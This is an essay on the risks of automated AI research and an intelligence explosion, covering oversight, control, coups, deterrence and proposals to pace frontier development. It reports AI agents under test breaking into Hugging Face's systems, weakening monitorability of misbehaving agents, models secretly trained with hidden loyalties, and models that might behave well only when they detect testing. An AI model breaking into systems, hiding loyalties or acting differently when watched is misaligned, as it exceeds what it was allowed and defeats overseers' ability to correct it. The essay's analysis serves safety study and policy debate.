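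The LessWrong essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes more favourable assumptions: AI is fairly well behaved, experiments on weaker systems are informative, and defences stop any system that tries to run out of control. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI reliable goals. Its guess is that most biological humans would still die within roughly 10 to 80 years. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, so those that seek more resources would multiply at the expense of the rest. If one lineage starts with 1 per cent of all resources and doubles its holdings every year, while the others' holdings grow by 50 per cent a year, it owns half of everything after 16 years.

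That calculation works only if nobody restrains the fast-growing lineage. Human societies restrain companies and groups that grow at others' expense, though not always successfully. The essay accepts that a coalition of AI systems and people could do the same, but argues that it would have to form early, before competition had selected for systems that didn't care. The conclusion depends on a long chain of guesses about minds that don't exist yet, and the essay acknowledges that it is very uncertain. But it makes a good case that a calm first decade wouldn't guarantee that the fifth would be calm.

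### Learning, defending and deciding faster

The main argument for a slower transition is that it gives people time to learn from early failures. Weaker AI systems would fail first and do less damage, and people could fix the causes before stronger systems arrived. How well this works depends on how many attempts people get. STOC meets once a year, so its organisers can first apply the lessons of their 2027 rules in 2028. At the late-2026 rate, AI time horizons grow tenfold between conferences. If progress slowed to a doubling every two years, the organisers could try six or seven sets of rules during the same tenfold growth.

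People can also learn only from failures they recognise. A stolen database or a withdrawn proof is obvious, but the relative loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come with rising incomes and rapid growth, so voters might see nothing to correct. More time helps less with slow harms that look like success than with sudden, visible ones.

AI can also help defenders directly. Microsoft's October repairs suggest that a rich organisation that controls its own software can use AI to repair it much faster. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber security long before it does so in general, which would give society practice before the hardest problems arrived. But AI-assisted defence protects only those who can use it. The hospital in the example above would benefit far more from a faster way to test and install repairs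 than from a faster way to write them.

Institutions could use AI too. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing it safely into policymaking and cite an experiment in which it helped people find common ground in democratic discussions. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start by removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. But they warn against leaving everything to future AI advisers, because some challenges will come before those advisers are good enough to trust.

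How much this would help depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose the regulator with the two-year rule spends one year on analysis and drafting, and another on public consultation and votes. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule would take a little over 13 months. Time horizons would then grow about thirteenfold before it came into force, instead of a hundredfold. That is nearly as good as going back to the slower progress of a few years ago. But if an intelligence explosion made AI progress ten times as fast, AI would advance by a decade's worth of progress during the year of consultation alone. The regulator would then have to either shorten the consultation, giving the public less say, or hold it before the explosion began.

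## Human control and the balance of power

Supervising an intelligence explosion will depend on people inside AI companies noticing when something goes wrong, but they will see less of the research as AI does more of it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An intelligence explosion could leave people without enough time or skill to do this work.

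### Research that fewer people understand

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month to its training code, and one in a thousand has a serious fault. Human reviewers check every change and catch 90 per cent of the faults, so they miss about one every ten months. The company then automates its research and makes ten times as many changes, but the same reviewers can check only a tenth of them. Ten faults now arise each month and about nine get through, roughly ninety times as many as before.

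AI reviewers could check the rest. If they also caught 90 per cent of the faults, only one a month would get through, no more per unit of progress than before. But Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so an AI reviewer might miss faults that another copy had introduced.

People who take less part in research also lose the expertise to find and fix problems. The OpenAI researchers who could still solve debugging tasks that GPT-6 could not had presumably spent years debugging. Someone hired in 2028 who has only read summaries that AI systems wrote of their own work won't have had that practice. The company might not notice the loss until its AI fails at something and no employee can explain why.

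Signs of trouble appeared in 2026, well before full automation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Neither case involved AI building its own successor. But if progress were ten times as fast, a five-week delay in acting on a warning would allow about as much progress as a year did at the 2026 pace.

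### Faults that pass to the next generation

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system that helps build its successor may pass on the fault. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones, but this could also happen unintentionally. Suppose an AI system gives slightly higher grades to answers that sound confident. Developers use its grades to train the next model, which sounds more confident as a result. That model then grades the answers used to train the one after it.

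The number of generations matters as well as the quality of each check. If every generation has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices and all its successors inherit, the chance that the newest model has one is 18 per cent after ten generations and 45 per cent after thirty. With a new generation every six months, the first ten take five years, and people might well discover the fault by accident in that time. At ten times the pace, the first ten take six months, which leaves much less time for an accidental discovery.

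The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless call loss of control "highly likely and the default" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) if people start fully automated AI research at full speed. They argue that safeguards for present systems are only partly reliable, and that nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that a small early fault usually grows into a disaster, so "highly likely" is too strong.

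Their comparison with the first atomic bomb test is more persuasive, because it doesn't need an exact probability. Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Nobody could honestly claim that the chance of losing control of automated AI research is anywhere near that low.

### Safety research by AI

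The case for optimism is that AI can speed up the search for faults as well as the work that creates them. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. "Weak-to-strong" means using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. People supervising superhuman AI would be in a similar position, so the result is more relevant than a record on an ordinary coding test.

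This is still only one problem, and researchers could tell which solution was better. AI will probably do less to speed up research on safety questions that nobody has a good way to score, such as whether a model behaves well because it has the intended aims or because it can tell that someone is testing it.

An intelligence explosion would leave people less prepared for each new level of AI capability if safety research sped up less than the rest of AI research. If both went ten times as fast, the same amount of safety work would be done before each new level. But suppose people must judge the results of safety research themselves, and this takes a fifth of the time a whole project used to take. Safety research could then go at most five times as fast. If other AI research still went ten times as fast, at most half as much safety work would be done before each new level. Assigning more AI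 researchers to safety would mainly produce more results for the same people to judge.

This shortage of human judgement might be temporary. If early automated research produced a reliable way for AI to check AI, people could use it on later generations instead of judging everything themselves. I. J. Good's argument would then apply to safety as well, with each trustworthy system helping to build a better checker, provided people were right to trust the first system.

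The outcome also depends on how much computing power companies give to safety, which METR did not get to check at Anthropic.

### When three months become thirty

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to check its models more carefully. If it is three months ahead, it can pause development for three months and still be level with its nearest competitor. But if progress were ten times faster, the same pause would mean giving up thirty months of progress at today's pace, so the company would be much more tempted to skip the checks.

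The table follows two companies that start three months apart. Each progresses at ten times the ordinary pace for one year and then returns to the ordinary pace. The figures are months of progress at the ordinary pace, counted from the follower's starting point.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 12 | 123 | 93 | 30 |
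| 15 | 126 | 123 | 3 |

The follower is always three months behind the leader on the calendar. For nine months, though, the leader's AI is thirty months more advanced, about the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Once both companies have slowed down, the gap returns to three months.

A burst of progress therefore gives the leader a large advantage for a limited time. The advantage would become permanent only if the leader used that time to secure it, such as by taking control of more of the world's chips or sabotaging the follower's research. If progress kept accelerating instead of slowing down, the gap would keep growing without these steps. At twenty times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

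### How closely others follow

So far, rivals have stayed close behind. One measure is the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days these models took to match scores that the leading closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

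Other measures give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the lag in cyber security is about twice as long as Raschka's general estimate. A large lead in this field would be especially useful to an attacker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If progress were ten times as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, task length would double eight times in that period, and closed models could do tasks 256 times as long.

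The short lag between released models and open-weight ones is reassuring about abilities that companies have already released, but much less so about an explosion, because companies use their newest models internally first. If a company does so for three months before release, and open-weight models take another three months to match the released version, outsiders who rely on open-weight models are six months behind the company's own researchers. If progress were ten times faster, those six months would amount to five years of progress at the current pace. If the company stopped releasing its best models, open-weight models could catch up with its released models while falling further behind its internal ones.

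The real lag would probably grow, because open-weight developers learn from the models that leading companies release. They can see what is possible, train their own models on the released models' answers, and use the released models to write code. They can do none of this with a model that stays inside a company, though they would still learn from published research and from employees who change jobs. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a lagging country might stay close by stealing models well into an intelligence explosion, but with fewer chips it might not be able to compete even with the same models.

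Companies have a reason to keep releasing models. Suppose a company uses half its inference chips to serve customers. If it turned all its customers away, it could double its AI research workforce, but with the elasticity of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use as their median, software progress would speed up by only 23 per cent. The company would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips. It might accept that for a few months if it thought the lead would be decisive, but it would find it hard to do so for years.

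Companies may also keep models internal out of caution. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. Such delays may protect the public from a dangerous model, but they also prolong the time that people inside the company have a better model than anyone else.

### How many people it takes to seize power

A large lead matters within countries too. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out decrees, so an attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection. Such a coup would be planned, unlike the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens without anyone planning it.

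Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs ten would stay secret about nine times out of ten. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since a soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse too. That makes the large plot even more vulnerable once the first few people have turned against it.

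Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could take advantage of this. A head of state could commission military AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to serve his own interests, and those models might pass the loyalty on when they helped build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, attack computer networks or win over officials.

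The route through the army would probably open last, because a leader could do without soldiers only after the armed forces had handed most of their work to AI and robots, and AI takes longest to deploy where mistakes are dangerous. Secret loyalties and exclusive access don't require that change. They could become a danger while AI still runs mostly in data centres, so they are the more urgent concern for the next ten years.

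Exclusive access is also worth less if other people's models are nearly as good. A company director whose AI is three months ahead of everyone else's has an advantage, but the courts, the police and the press could resist with AI that is almost as capable. If the lead were thirty months of progress, they might not even be able to tell what the company's AI was doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools designed to strengthen the checks between their branches, and that they consider requiring AI systems to obey the law. That would help only if somebody could verify that a system had no hidden loyalty.

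### Acting before a rival's lead is decisive

Governments can make the same calculation about one another. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country far enough ahead in AI might gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so large that even its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. If a rival expects the leader's advantage to grow from three months to thirty, its best chance of stopping the leader is before that happens. The United States reasoned in a similar way in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

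Fear of falling behind can also make leaders accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were letting a rival win. The two dangers therefore make each other worse, because the prospect of a decisive lead gives governments a reason to neglect oversight.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to dominate others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which nuclear powers promised to retaliate after an attack. This kind of deterrence depends instead on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues believe great powers are already in this position,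 and they want to make it more stable. They recommend, for example, that countries agree on the steps by which a dispute would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

Delaney divides the claim that such threats will restrain AI development into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely, by Delaney's estimate). Second, China must carry out sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months (60 per cent). Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The percentages are personal judgements, but even if each step were 80 per cent likely, the whole sequence would be only slightly more likely than not.

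A common criticism is that there is no clear line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that fully autonomous AI research is a suitable line, and that vague threats can also deter. For instance, American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threat.

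The objection is still serious because AI research becomes automated gradually. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches ten times its starting level about seven and a half months later. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled. A foreign government would have much worse information when deciding whether to attack. If it waited until the acceleration was unmistakable, it might have only a few months left. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an explosion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which fits the calculations of training time and research effort better.

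Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that the threat of sabotage may not be severe enough, because a country that ignores it risks losing only the project it would have given up by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the country to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its rivals could escalate further if it refused to negotiate. The extra spending would slow a project down without stopping it. The risk of escalation would be a stronger deterrent, but mainly because escalation would bring the countries closer to war.

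*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them both up, but it warns that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that the race creates a motive for an attack, but a government that had publicly promised sabotage would lose credibility by holding back, which would give it an extra reason to strike even when its intelligence about its rival was poor.

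Deterrence also requires rivals to be able to see and reach one another's projects. Delaney concludes that supporters of deterrence should not want companies to adopt the highest level of computer security, even though Hendrycks and colleagues want stronger security to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Companies might be able to keep out criminals but not a great power's spies. But spies who can watch a project may also be able to steal its models, which would shrink the lead that the rival feared.

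## Proposals to slow or supervise automated AI research

Governments and companies could prevent an intelligence explosion even if the feedback loop were strong enough to cause one, so the ten-year estimate included the chance that nobody stops it. They could also make a fast transition more orderly, for instance by limiting progress to three times the ordinary pace when it would otherwise reach ten times.

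### Seeing, pacing and preparing

Chan and colleagues set out the fullest list of options in September 2026, starting with ways to show outsiders how far companies have automated their research. Companies use their newest models internally first, so they could automate most of their research before anyone outside knew. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or don't say which figures companies must report. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting measures such as the share of research contributions that AI makes, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Outside auditors would check the figures and could work inside the company permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power stations.

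Visibility would not slow research by itself, but it could help governments decide when to use the second kind of measure, pacing. A pacing rule sets a condition that a company must meet before it continues its research. The company might have to show that it can monitor its automated research, or keep the growth in its models' capabilities below a limit for each period. Chan and colleagues also want data centre operators to be able to pause particular research jobs, so that they would not have to shut down everything else in an emergency.

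Preparation would barely change the chance of an intelligence explosion, but it could make the transition less disorderly. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, an international crisis or an AI system that had escaped control, and rehearse them in war games. They would also use AI to speed up their own work, and give citizens' groups AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses of the technology. These measures should be the easiest to adopt, because a country can prepare without falling behind its rivals.

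### The proposals of late 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want the means to slow down in case that becomes necessary, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the statement doesn't call for a pause.

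Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

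His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises its five parts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not train or deploy more capable models without matching gains in safety. Finally, a model could not help improve its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

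Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to competition and pressure from investors.

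The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say these limits should evolve, and that companies should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Unlike a waiting period, which delays the use of a stronger model, these limits restrict how strong a model may be. Because the limits can always rise, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if companies cannot meet the conditions for passing the next limit, but OpenAI has not yet described those conditions in detail.

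Such limits need a metric, and Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power. Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on perplexity would catch at least part of a software intelligence explosion.

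Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in reply. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If two companies stopped at the same perplexity and one then did ten times as much reinforcement learning, that company might end up with a far better AI researcher while still complying with the limit.

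The objection is serious because reasoning models, which apparently caused the last clear step up in AI capabilities, depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with other measurements, so the two companies may disagree less than it seems, but they would still have to find those other measurements.

### How much a 60-day wait would slow the loop

How much a waiting period slows progress depends on the generation time, which is the time it takes to complete one loop. The table shows the pace of progress as a share of the pace without a wait, assuming that each generation brings the same gain and that no useful research happens during the wait.

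| Generation time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

A fixed wait between AI generations slows progress much more when generations are short. It is well suited to an intelligence explosion because it would slow progress fairly little while each generation took half a year, and severely only if generations shrank to weeks.

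The table exaggerates the effect, because the company's staff and its older models would keep working. Suppose that AI has raised a company's pace of research to 1.7 times what it would be without AI, and that AI's contribution, the extra 0.7, doubles every five months. With a 60-day wait, researchers use AI that is two months older than the newest, so its contribution falls to about 0.53. Progress then runs at 1.53 times the rate without AI, about a tenth slower than it would be without the wait. A 14-day wait would slow progress by less than 3 per cent.

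Even if work continued, no model could help build a successor until 60 days after its own training, so the loop could repeat at most six times a year. By Ord's theorem, this limit rules out infinite capability in finite time, but it still allows an explosion in the sense used here, because six generations could deliver ten years of progress in one year if each brought 20 months' worth. With a 14-day wait, the loop could repeat 26 times a year, and each generation would need to bring less than five months' worth.

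In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations separate current AI from AI that nobody can stop. Anthropic's own wait of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two he hopes for. Both totals are upper limits because they assume no progress during the waits.

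A company could also avoid much of the delay if the rule covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", the phrase in Amodei's proposal. Ten improvements of 3 per cent each compound to 34 per cent, though none looks significant alone. Changes to the instructions and tools around an existing model might escape the rule entirely. To prevent this, an agency would have to measure the total gain since the last wait, including gains from instructions and tools.

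### What governments had agreed

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to do much more to monitor AI development than to slow it. In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of these measures limits how fast the companies may automate their research.

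After a summit in September, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

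Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is only a proposal so far, and Britain may have to persuade countries whose companies are far behind in AI as well as the two whose companies lead.

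### Rivals and verification

The most common objection to pacing is that rivals won't comply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might each prefer that both wait rather than that neither does. But each gains by not waiting, whatever the other does, so neither waits.

A law can bind every company in a country at once and punish those that cheat. Companies can also do a little on their own. According to Axios, Altman said the breach of Hugging Face's systems had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. Häggström thinks companies should do far more, because one that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. His argument is strongest if the company is ahead and others learn from its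 models. A company level with its rivals would gain the world little time by stopping alone.

The objection is stronger between countries. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so waiting 12 to 18 months could use up their lead if China didn't wait too. They could probably wait a few months without China's cooperation and stay ahead, but probably not a year or more, unless their slower progress also slowed the Chinese companies that learn from it. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports.

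An agreement also does little if nobody can check that it is being followed. A software explosion would be hard for outsiders to detect because the hardware they can observe would barely change. Amodei proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. Evaluators could then see which models were working on which projects, but they would often have to judge what the work was for. Anthropic's wait, for example, exempts safety research, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful as a researcher.

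Evaluators would also need to be in place beforehand. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than a 60-day wait, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories soon. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund verification methods now, so that they are available if both countries later want an agreement. A reliable agreement would also give countries less reason to attack a rival's project first.

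### Delayed benefits, incumbents and abuse of power

Slower AI progress could lead to more deaths by delaying new treatments. If a treatment that would save 100,000 people a year arrives a year late, 100,000 more people die. The best reply is that a waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to build its successors. Doctors and biologists could use the model straight away if it were safe to release. Many drugs would also spend years in clinical trials regardless of the pace of AI progress, though a drug discovered a year later will usually reach patients a year later.

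David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The companies do have interests at stake. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Pachocki and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also helped write the September paper with Chan.

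But a waiting period for new frontier models mainly holds back the leaders, and a capability limit would let followers catch up. Reporting and auditing rules are more likely to favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. Some bills therefore cover only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine closely who pays for each rule, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

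Companies that agreed with each other to hold back products might also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. But a government agency that can block training or lengthen a wait could use that power to favour one company or punish another.

Fixed rules would reduce the danger. A law could apply the same wait to every company whose models pass a published threshold, and require the agency to give reasons that a court could review. But companies can plan around a fixed threshold, as Kaplan fears they would with perplexity, and several generations of AI may be built before a court rules. Lawmakers would therefore have to leave officials some discretion to deal with companies that game the rules. To limit the risk, lawmakers could have evaluators from several independent organisations judge whether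 a company had met the conditions, and make any extension of the wait expire unless the agency justified it again.
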